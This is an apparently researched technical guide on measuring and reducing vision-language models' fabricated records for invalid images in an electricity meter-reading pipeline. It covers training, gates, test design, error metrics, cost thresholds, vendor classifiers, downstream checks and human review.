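The main test covers 15 training runs on the ten small open models compared earlier. Before training, the models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of invalid images. After both training stages, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. Some of the test questions had been used in earlier development, but the range was similar on the 288 that hadn't, at 2.0% to 12.0%. These rates are probably too high because the judge overcounts mirages.

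The kind of invalid image matters a great deal. The table shows averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image | Mirages before | Mirages after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Another domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Same domain, wrong image | 37.5% | 24.4% |

All 15 runs had this order after training. The remaining mirages occurred mostly where the wrong image looked like the valid one. In one run, the rate for same-domain images was 1.8% in the least similar third and 37.5% in the most similar third. So training should deal with the black frame and the dog, while the gas meter may remain a problem. (Part of the similarity effect reflects differences between domains, since two chest X-rays look more alike than two street scenes.)

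Declining carried over to new subjects. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage ten times, each time leaving out one of the ten domains and testing on it. The average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when they trained on all ten. On MMStar, whose invalid images they made by a different method, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy stayed about the same. Training did not help on HallusionBench, which mostly tests whether models misread valid images.

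Training also made the model much less sensitive to the prompt. The direct-answer instruction that had doubled the original model's mirage rate raised the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%. This is encouraging for extraction, but the trained model was still free to decline in its usual sentence. Constrained decoding would block that sentence, so the supplier has to train with targets that fit the extraction schema.

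### Which examples matter

Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second stage on different sets of examples to find out what produces the effect. After training on valid images alone, or on valid and black images, the model still answered nearly all wrong images. The table gives the other main results, all from training sets that included valid images.

| Other training examples | Mirages: black | Mirages: same domain | Mirages: another domain | Valid images declined |
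|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-domain wrong images | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Images from another domain | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| Both kinds and black images | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Random wrong images and black images | 0.0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
| Generic refusals | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Generic refusals pair a valid image with a question that nobody could answer from it. After training on them, the model had an overall mirage rate of 77.3%, compared with 44.7% for the original model. It had learned to react to certain wordings. It declined more than half of the invalid inputs in the document domains, where the questions resembled the refusal examples, and almost none in the others. Two more runs gave similar results. So for the supplier, adding unanswerable questions about good meter photos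 would teach the model very little about receipts.

Random wrong images worked about as well for training as carefully chosen ones, even when the model was tested on same-domain images and 85% of the random images came from other domains. Accuracy on valid images was 3.4 points lower, though it is unclear whether this difference matters. Whether the model learned one or two sentences for declining also did not matter. Training apparently needs to pair the same question with images that support it and images that do not.

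These results don't rule out a benefit from training on lookalikes. About one in six same-domain images still produced a mirage with either training set, and no experiment focused on a single lookalike as close as a gas meter is to an electricity meter.

### The cost in good images

Training also makes models decline good images, and how often this happens varies unpredictably. The table shows repeated runs of the full recipe that differ only in the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples.

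| Model and seed | Mirages | Valid images declined | Correct on valid images (change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 0 | 14.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% (+5.6) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 1 | 5.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% (−0.6) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 2 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% (−1.3) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 3 | 12.1% | 7.1% | 51.7% (+4.7) |
| InternVL3-8B, seed 0 | 13.5% | 6.2% | 49.6% (−3.3) |
| InternVL3-8B, seed 1 | 2.9% | 44.3% | 35.9% (−17.0) |
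| Gemma-3-12B, seed 0 | 13.4% | 5.2% | 52.0% (+2.2) |
| Gemma-3-12B, seed 1 | 5.4% | 22.3% | 45.3% (−4.5) |

The model with the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, also declined 44.3% of valid images, so no electricity supplier could use it. A mirage rate is weak evidence that training worked unless the model's false abstention rate is reported with it.

Trained models also decline more valid images as image quality falls. As blur increased, the model declined 22%, 27%, 44% and then 75% of images after second-stage training, while the original model's rate rose from 10% to 27%. Some of this increase is justified, because the original model's accuracy fell by about half over the same range. But the training set contained no blurred images, so nothing taught the model to distinguish blurred displays it can still read from those it can't.

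### Moving the balance after training

Most of the difference between seeds is adjustable. Both of TIDE's sentences for declining begin with the same token, so adding a number b to the model's score for that token at the first step multiplies the odds of starting to decline by e^b. For example, b = −1.79 divides the odds by six, which lowers a probability of 0.60 (odds of 1.5) to 0.20 (odds of 0.25).

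Ahmed and colleagues applied this bias to a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that declined 29.2% of valid images in the development set. Setting b = −1.79 cut that to 10.0% and raised accuracy from 45.4% to 54.0%, but it also raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. They adjusted another seed, which had declined too rarely, in the opposite direction. The two seeds' mirage rates differed by 8.1 points before the adjustment and by at most 2.7 points at matched rates of false abstention. But the bias can't remove the underlying confusion. With false abstention at 10%, the two models still produced mirages on 27% and 31% of the same-domain images.

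The supplier's records all begin with the same brace, so a bias on the first token would do nothing. The bias would have to apply where the model chooses the status, to favour or discourage "unreadable", "not_electricity_meter" and "no_image". This works with constrained decoding because all three values are allowed, but the supplier needs to be able to adjust the scores at that one position.

CLIP-UP has a comparable control, which mixes random noise into the extra embedding. In one setting with LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding noise recovered 2.6 points of accuracy on answerable questions but lowered the share of pairs handled correctly by 3.8 points.

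### Training compared with a gate

On mirages alone, a good gate can match training. Ahmed and colleagues made the comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the main difference was how many correct answers remained. (The accuracy figures come from a different judge than those in the table of seeds.)

| Method | Mirages | Valid images declined | Correct on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
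| SigLIP gate | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Gate using a hidden-state probe | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| TIDE, both stages | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| TIDE, second stage only | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

The SigLIP gate rejected fewer valid images than the two-stage model but lost more correct answers. A gate does not account for whether the model can answer, so it rejects easy questions along with hard ones. Training also improves the model's answers to valid questions, which offsets some of the correct answers lost.

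Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest mirage rate before training, which helps the gate, because the untrained model still answers any invalid image the gate lets through. Across 13 runs on various models with matched false abstention, the trained model had clearly fewer mirages in nine and the gate in one. The gap was largest for InternVL3.5-8B. When both methods declined 2.6% of valid images, the gate left mirages on 32.5% of invalid images and the trained model on 16.5%. Using both together didn't help much. Putting a gate in front of the trained Qwen model lowered mirages from 6.0% to 3.9% but raised false abstention from 29.2% to 43.8%.

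A gate is still the obvious choice if the supplier rents a commercial model whose weights it can't train. It also keeps working when the provider replaces that model, whereas an adapter fits only the model it was trained on. The supplier can change a gate's threshold in a minute, with no risk that an unlucky random seed will spoil a training run. The gate's accuracy problem may be smaller with a threshold tuned to meters. If most of the supplier's unusable uploads are receipts, pets and black frames, a lenient gate may be all it needs. Training is more attractive if the supplier already runs an open model, especially if it plans to fine-tune that model on meter photos anyway, because fine-tuning on clean photos alone would make the problem worse.

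### A training set for the meter reader

A first attempt could use only TIDE's second stage, with about 4,000 photos as inputs and complete records as targets. The numbers below are an untested starting point.

| Photos | Number | Target status |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photos of electricity meters | 1,500 | complete |
| Difficult but legible photos, such as torchlight, mild blur or a dog beside the meter | 500 | complete |
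| One field missing or illegible | 300 | partial |
| Electricity meters with no legible field | 500 | unreadable |
| Gas and water meters | 500 | not_electricity_meter |
| Receipts, bills and other printed pages | 300 | not_electricity_meter |
| Pets, fences, floors and other photos | 300 | not_electricity_meter |
| Black or blank frames | 100 | no_image |

The 500 difficult photos are meant to limit false abstention. Without them, the model could learn to decline any blurry or cluttered photo. Gas and water meters get a large share because the remaining mirages in TIDE occurred mostly on lookalikes, although the evidence that training on lookalikes helps is weak.

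For a gas meter, the target might be this invented record:

```json
{"status": "not_electricity_meter",
 "reason": "The display shows m³, so this is a gas or water meter.",
 "serial_number": null, "reading": null, "unit": null}
```

The model will learn to imitate the reasons, so someone should check them against the photos. For partial records, the legible fields keep their values and only the missing ones are null.

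The supplier should take the unusable photos from its own past uploads where it can, so that the model learns to check for a meter rather than recognise where the photo came from. If the prompts for meter photos include last month's reading, the prompts for photos of dogs and receipts must include one too. Otherwise, the model will learn to decline whenever the reading is missing.

Because results vary so much between seeds, the supplier should train several versions and compare both error rates on photos not used in training. It should split the photos by meter rather than at random, because customers photograph the same meter every month and the model could otherwise recognise a serial number from training.

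## Testing refusal in a deployed extraction system

The supplier has to send receipts through its own system and count how often the system returns a record, because published benchmarks can't provide that rate. The hard parts are choosing the photos and interpreting the results when unusable uploads are rare.

### A test set for the meter reader

The test set needs every kind of upload that the system should treat differently. The numbers below are a suggestion.

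| Photos | Number | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary valid photos | 1,000 | complete |
| Difficult but legible photos | 300 | complete |
| One field missing or illegible | 300 | partial, with null for that field |
| Electricity meters with no legible field | 300 | unreadable |
| Gas and water meters | 300 | not_electricity_meter |
| Receipts, bills and other printed pages | 300 | not_electricity_meter |
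| Pets, fences and other unrelated photos | 300 | not_electricity_meter |
| Black frames, corrupt files and requests without an image | 50 | no_image |

The printed pages should include old electricity bills. The last row has few photos because black frames look much alike. The supplier can test for photos of a neighbour's meter without extra pictures by pairing valid photos with the wrong customer accounts. The test photos should not come from any meter the supplier used for training or for choosing a threshold.

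Every photo should go through the production system, with the same resizing, prompt, schema, decoding settings and parser. A test in a chat window would miss the effects of the format. The supplier should count refusals written in prose separately, as Usman does, because they add no false reading to the database but leave the customer without instructions.

Automatic retries need testing too. Suppose a model responds to the dog image with an unparseable explanation 80% of the time and an invented record 20% of the time. If the attempts are independent and the software makes up to three, stopping at the first valid JSON, the chance of an invented record rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

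### What to count

Six measures cover most of what the supplier needs to know.

| Measure | Count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | Unusable images for which the system returns a record | All unusable images |
| False abstention rate | Valid images that the system declines or rejects | All valid images |
| Coverage | Images for which the system returns a record | All images |
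| Error rate among accepted inputs | Returned records with a wrong or unsupported value | All returned records |
| Fabrication rate for a field | Images that don't support the field but get a value | All images that don't support the field |
| Omission rate for a field | Images that support the field but get null | All images that support the field |

Here, "record" means a record with at least one value filled in. The last two measures follow Ferguson and colleagues' scoring. They count a hallucination when the correct value is null and the model returns something else, and an omission when a correct value exists and the model leaves it out.

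Field-level measures matter most for photos that lack one field. Suppose the serial number is outside the frame in all 300 of these photos, and the system invents one in 24 of them. Returning a record was correct every time, so the false acceptance rate doesn't change, but the fabrication rate for the serial number is 8%.

The supplier also needs a rule for answers that express doubt. The scoring rubric in *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) does not count a response as an abstention if it notes a limitation and then commits to an answer. By that rule, a reading of 18213 counts as an answer even if the model writes in the "reason" field that the display was too blurred to read with certainty.

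It helps to calculate the measures twice, once on the model's raw output and once on what reaches the billing database. If the model returns a status of "not_electricity_meter" with a reading of 18452, it has fabricated the reading, but the system as a whole has declined correctly if its software then discards that reading. If the supplier looked only at the final result, this software check could hide that a new model was much worse at declining.

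Coverage and the error rate among accepted inputs depend on the mix of uploads. Nearly half of the uploads in this test set are unusable, presumably a far larger share than customers send. The supplier should therefore measure the rates for each row separately and weight them by how common each kind of upload is in practice.

### Why the usual scores miss the failure

Companies usually judge an extraction system by its accuracy on valid documents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Data Automation launches instruction optimization for your document blueprints* (2025) announces a tool that improves extraction instructions and then reports exact match rates and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall). AWS presents these scores as a reason to be confident that the setup is ready for production. But a system that returns a record for every irrelevant image, such as a photo of a dog, can still get a perfect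 score if the customer's test documents are all valid.

Checking the output against the schema doesn't fill the gap, because the invented record for the dog is valid too. Even on suitable inputs, validity is a weak guide. On one set of sports results, Ferguson and colleagues found that 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. (The scoring was strict about lists, so many individual values in those outputs were right.)

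In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) show how much both scores can miss. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2,998 synthetic bank cheques and tested it on 750 others, where it had an F1 score of 0.983 and no JSON failures. They then gave it 400 Indian-style cheques from a public dataset, and it returned the date 06/05/2024 for every one, even though the prompt included an instruction to return an empty string for an unreadable field. The year 2024 had appeared in every training record.

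The experiment shows that a model can return a plausible date without reading it from the picture, even when its scores on familiar documents are excellent. It doesn't measure how the model treats irrelevant images, because these cheques were valid documents in an unfamiliar style. The ranking of two models can also reverse on unfamiliar documents. SmolVLM2-2.2B scored 0.906 on the original test, below the 3B Qwen model, but on the Indian cheques it scored 0.788 and the Qwen model scored 0.593.

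Patel and colleagues recommend setting a minimum "coverage" when choosing a model, but they define coverage as the share of inputs that produce well-formed output. By that definition, returning a record for the dog raises coverage. A supplier that compares its coverage with published figures should check which definition those figures are based on.

### When most rejections are mistakes

A gate can be quite accurate even when most of the photos it rejects are valid. Suppose 2% of 10,000 uploads are irrelevant, and the gate catches 95% of those but wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. It would reject 190 irrelevant images and 490 valid ones.

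| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Valid | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Of the 680 rejections, 490 are mistakes, or 72%. There are 49 times as many valid images as irrelevant ones, so even a small error rate on the valid ones produces many wrong rejections. In general, if π is the share of uploads that are irrelevant, s is the share of those that the gate catches and f is the false abstention rate, then

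share of rejections that are mistakes = (1 − π)f / [πs + (1 − π)f]

At the same 95% catch rate, lowering the false abstention rate to 2% would reduce the share of rejections that are mistaken to 51%, and lowering the rate to 0.5% would reduce that share to 21%.

The gate is still useful because it reduces the number of irrelevant records that reach the next stage from 200 to 10, or about 0.1% of everything accepted. Ordinary misreadings probably matter more then. If the model misreads 1% of the accepted meters, that adds about 93 wrong records, and the error rate among accepted inputs is (10 + 93) / 9,320, or 1.1%.

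A test with many unusable images makes this problem hard to see. Laroca and colleagues tested a meter-reading system that predates VLMs on 4,000 readable photos and 1,000 unreadable ones. It accepted 3,990 of the readable photos and rejected 989 of the unreadable ones, so 10 of its 999 rejections (1%) were mistakes. If the same error rates held when only 2% of photos were unreadable, about 11% of its rejections would be mistakes, which would still be very good.

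### Choosing a threshold from costs

Whether 490 needless retakes are acceptable depends on what 10 false records cost. If a false acceptance costs A and a false abstention costs R, the expected cost over N uploads is

N × [π(1 − s)A + (1 − π)fR]

The table compares hypothetical settings for one gate on the same 10,000 uploads. A needless retake costs $1, mostly for sending messages and taking calls from customers who give up. The last three columns show the total cost if each false acceptance costs $2, $20 or $100.

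| Setting | Irrelevant caught | Valid rejected | At $2 | At $20 | At $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 0% | $400 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Lenient | 80% | 0.5% | $129 | $849 | $4,049 |
| Moderate | 90% | 1.5% | $187 | $547 | $2,147 |
| Strict | 95% | 5% | $510 | $690 | $1,490 |
| Very strict | 99% | 15% | $1,474 | $1,510 | $1,670 |

The strict setting is cheapest if a false record costs $100, but the moderate setting is cheapest if it costs $20. Moving from moderate to strict stops 10 more false records but causes 343 more retakes, so it saves money only if a false record costs more than about 34 retakes.

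The $2 column could apply if a later comparison with the customer's account stopped nearly every false record before billing. The strict gate would then cost more than having no gate. The supplier should therefore set the threshold only after it knows what the other checks catch.

Similar reasoning applies to photos that are valid but hard to read. Laroca and colleagues ranked readings by the recognition model's confidence and discarded the lowest. On legible meters from the field, the error rate fell from 3.0% to 1.4% when they discarded 5% of the readings, and to 0.8% when they discarded 15%. Most of the improvement came from the first 5%. They say that service companies accept an accuracy above 99%, which the system reached with 15% discarded, but a supplier that asks customers for photos may prefer some errors to that many retakes.

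### How many photos are enough

Suppose the system declines all 300 receipts, bills and other pages in the test. The true false acceptance rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

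That is about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. For this supplier, 1% would be good enough, because it allows at most about two false records among 200 irrelevant uploads. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 photos without a failure.

A few false acceptances noticeably raise the upper limit on the true rate. With 3 in 300, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.6%.

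The calculation requires independent trials from the population that the supplier cares about. Three hundred photos of the same dog would provide little more evidence than one. Each of the main kinds of unusable image has its own 300 photos because a result pooled across kinds can't be applied to each one. If only 50 of the 300 photos had been of gas meters, which are the images most likely to get through, a perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6% for gas meters.

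The 1,000 ordinary valid photos are for estimating the false abstention rate. If the system rejects 50 of them, the estimate is 5%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. In the earlier example, that margin is roughly 130 customers per 10,000 uploads.

### What deployed systems do

The large cloud providers sell document services that sort inputs by type before extracting fields. Sorting can improve extraction as well as filter inputs. In *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), replacing type-specific prompts with one long prompt for all 16 document types lowered F1 by 18 points. The meter reader handles only one input type, so it would gain mainly from the filtering.

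Sorting images by type filters out irrelevant ones only if the classifier can reject them or put them in a separate class. According to Microsoft's *Document Intelligence custom classification model*, Azure's trained classifier tries to assign every document to one of its classes. Microsoft advises developers who expect other document types to set a confidence threshold or add examples to an "other" class. Azure also lets developers combine several extraction models into a composed model, which picks the best match for each document but can't ignore any document.

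Azure's newer service, Content Understanding, needs no training examples, only the names and descriptions of up to 200 categories. But Microsoft warns that unless the developer includes an "other" category, the service forces every file into one of the defined categories. A meter-reading system with only the categories "mechanical meter" and "digital meter" would therefore classify a photo of a dog as one of the two.

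Google Cloud's *Create, use, and manage a custom document classifier* also includes an "other" label in its example. A model version from August 2025 supports this kind of catch-all class better, and confidence scores for these classifiers are still in preview.

Amazon's Bedrock Data Automation uses "blueprints", which act as schemas. AWS's *Custom output and blueprints* explains that a project can have up to 40 document blueprints, and that the service tries to send each document to the one with the best-matching layout. AWS's *OutputSegment* lists MATCH and NO_MATCH as possible statuses for the result. Developers can also name a fallback blueprint for documents that match nothing, as AWS's *DocumentCustomOutputConfiguration* describes. A fallback that asked for a serial number and a reading would defeat the purpose of the check, because the service would try to extract those fields from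 unmatched documents.

Amazon's service would help the meter reader less if it processed the uploads as images rather than documents. A project can have only one image blueprint, so the service can't choose between types. According to AWS's *Blueprints*, image blueprints also return no confidence score, while document blueprints return one for each field.

Users' reports suggest that an "other" class and a confidence threshold can both fail. Estacio (2025), in *Why is Azure AI Document Intelligence Custom Classifier labeling a blank page*, describes a classifier that labelled a nearly empty page with some numbers at the top as "Prescription" with high confidence, even though the training data already had an "Others" class with similar pages. *Document Classifier failing to classify unstructured docs*, a thread on the software company Appian's forum, describes a classifier trained on 21 medical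 certificates and 12 statutory documents. It labelled unrelated files, including a training exercise, as medical certificates with high confidence. People post on support forums when something goes wrong, so these cases don't show how often such failures happen.

Microsoft's *Teaching a Vision Model to See Like a Human Annotator* (2026) also describes a pipeline that turns images into fixed fields, in this case for a catalogue of 50,000 images of characters, scenes and props. Each image passes through a guard, then GPT-4.1 with a strict schema, then a ten-stage validator. The validator changes any value outside the permitted list to "unknown", deletes every character or prop that the model has marked as not visible, and logs each deletion.

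According to Microsoft, the prompt handled most cases, and the validator caught the remaining 5–10%, where background information had led the model to report things that weren't in the picture. However, the visibility mark comes from the same model that may have invented the object, so this rule keeps an invented sword if the model marks it as visible. Microsoft doesn't explain what the guard checks, and it reports no test with irrelevant images. Its numerical results are for search quality.

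Neither these vendors nor the companies that use their services seem to have published field results on irrelevant uploads, so it is unknown how often customers send such images or how often deployed systems turn them into records. The 2% in the calculations above is an assumption, and the supplier should replace it with a count from its own uploads. The closest field evidence for meters is the test by Laroca and colleagues, but employees of the electricity company took those photos, and the unusable ones all showed unreadable meters.

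### Checks after the model

After the model produces a record, the supplier can compare it with information the model didn't have. The format rules are checked first, but both false records pass them. Laroca and colleagues suggest requiring the reading to be at least as high as last month's. The receipt's 18452 also passes this check, because it is 239 kWh above the previous reading.

An upper limit makes the rule much stronger. If monthly use is normally between 100 and 400 kWh, only 301 of the 100,000 possible five-digit readings are acceptable, so a random number would pass about 0.3% of the time. But an invented reading isn't necessarily random. If the prompt includes last month's reading, the model can easily produce a number slightly above it. The supplier should keep that reading out of the prompt and use it only in the check. This also avoids the kind of bias Microsoft saw when its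 model received background information.

The serial number can also be compared with the one on the account. An invented eight-digit number will almost never match, unless the prompt contains the right one for the model to copy. This comparison also catches the neighbour's meter and usually the receipt, but not an old bill that prints the customer's own serial number. It can also produce false abstentions, for example when a technician has replaced the meter and nobody has updated the account. If only one digit differs, a misreading is more likely than a wrong meter, so a person could compare the photo with the account.

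Services that have no account to compare with can check whether the values in the document are consistent with each other. *UNIKIE-BENCH* describes an error in which a model read a tax of 2.32 as 4.32. A format rule would accept either number, but the amounts on the receipt would no longer add up. An invented receipt might still add up, so this check is better at finding misreadings than fabrications.

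The supplier could also check where each value appears in the picture by having the model return the coordinates of the display, then cropping that area and reading it again in a separate request. The dog photo has no digits to find, but the receipt does, so the second request also has to ask what kind of object the digits are on. Laroca and colleagues' system similarly finds the counter before reading any digits, and it located the counter in all but 14 of 5,000 test photos. Every photo showed a meter, however, so the test doesn't show how often the system would mistakenly find a counter on a receipt.

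### Human review

People can check the cases that software can't settle, but they can't check every record, so systems usually send them the ones with low confidence. Google Cloud's *Custom extractor overview* describes using confidence scores for individual fields to trigger manual review. This works well for a blurred digit but less well for the receipt, because the model may put its printed numbers in the wrong fields with high confidence.

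A random sample of accepted records can reveal errors of this kind only if they are fairly common. With 10 irrelevant images among 9,320 accepted, a reviewer who looked at 300 random records would have a 28% chance of seeing any of them. The supplier will find more by reviewing the accepted photos with the lowest gate scores, or those where two checks disagree. It should still review a small random sample, because a new problem may not affect any existing score.

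Suppliers may have to build or buy the review tools separately. Amazon's human review service can select cases by confidence or at random, according to AWS's *Use Cases and Examples Using Amazon A2I*. But AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* says the service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* says Google's equivalent became unavailable after 16 January 2025 and recommends partner companies instead.

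### What the customer is told

The message for each status should be specific. For "unreadable", it could suggest moving to avoid a reflection. For "not_electricity_meter", it could show an example of a good photo. For "partial", it should ask only for the missing part.

The rejection message should allow for the system being wrong. If 72% of rejections are mistakes, a message such as "This is not an electricity meter" will usually go to someone who has photographed one. "We couldn't find an electricity meter in this photo" is more accurate and less annoying.

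A second attempt won't help everyone, because a gate that doesn't recognise a rare old meter may reject every photo of it. Two rejections in a row can therefore be more common than the 1 in 400 expected if each photo had an independent 5% chance of rejection. After a second rejection, the supplier should accept a typed reading or pass the photo to a person.

For accepted photos, the app can show the reading and ask the customer to confirm it. Someone who uploaded a receipt by mistake will probably notice, especially if the app shows the photo beside the reading.

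### Monitoring and retesting

The supplier should track how often each status occurs, each field is null and each later check fails. Microsoft found that a high rate of "unknown" for a field was an early sign that the model struggled with it. A sudden rise in "not_electricity_meter" could mean that customers have started sending a new kind of irrelevant photo, or that the gate doesn't recognise a new model of meter in their homes. Someone has to look at the photos to tell which.

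A fall in rejections also deserves attention, because the system may have started to accept more bad images. Repeated values are another useful signal. A count of the most common values would reveal the same date on 400 cheques, even though each record looks normal by itself. The supplier should add new kinds of upload to the test set but keep part of the set fixed so that results from different months remain comparable.

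Any change to the model, prompt, schema, threshold or image processing calls for a new test on both valid and unusable photos. Adding training data may not improve results. In *Decent results using the Custom Classification model for invoices got worse*, Gonzalez (2025) reports increasing a classifier's training set from 10 documents to 99 because its confidence scores for some real invoices were too low. Afterwards, it labelled obvious non-invoices as invoices with very high confidence.

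Some changes come from the provider. Google Cloud deprecated five pretrained versions of its custom extractor between April 2025 and March 2026. In August 2026, Microsoft's *From Sync APIs to support for the GPT-5 model series* (2026) announced support for a newer series of models in Content Understanding. Switching may improve extraction, but OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 show that a newer model can also answer far more often when the image is missing. The supplier should run both versions on the same photos before switching and look at every photo where the results differ.

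### People who send bad images on purpose

All these rates are based on the assumption that mistakes are honest, but some customers have a reason to avoid an accurate reading. *Image-based Automatic Dial Meter Reading in Unconstrained Scenarios* (2022) proposes that customers read their own meters through an app, which would give a dishonest customer control over the evidence. It also cites a 2019 report by Brazil's electricity regulator that attributes about 46% of an electricity company's non-technical losses to theft, tampering, broken meters and errors in reading or billing. That figure combines fraud with honest errors and doesn't concern photos from customers.

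A person who wants a false record can keep submitting images. If each irrelevant image has an independent 5% chance of passing the gate, the chance that at least one of 20 different images passes is 64%. The supplier can limit the number of attempts and send repeated failures to a person. Its messages also shouldn't reveal too much. If they included the expected serial number, for example, the customer could easily write it on a piece of paper and photograph it.

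For the test set, staff could spend a day trying to get false records through with handwritten numbers, edited photos and pictures of screens. The failures would show which tricks work, but the supplier shouldn't use their frequency to estimate the normal error rate.

A gate for irrelevant images should accept an old photo of the right meter, or one edited to show a lower reading, because both show the requested meter. A careful cheat is more likely to send one of these than a photo of a dog or a receipt, so the supplier needs other evidence, such as the customer's usual consumption or an occasional visit to read the meter in person.
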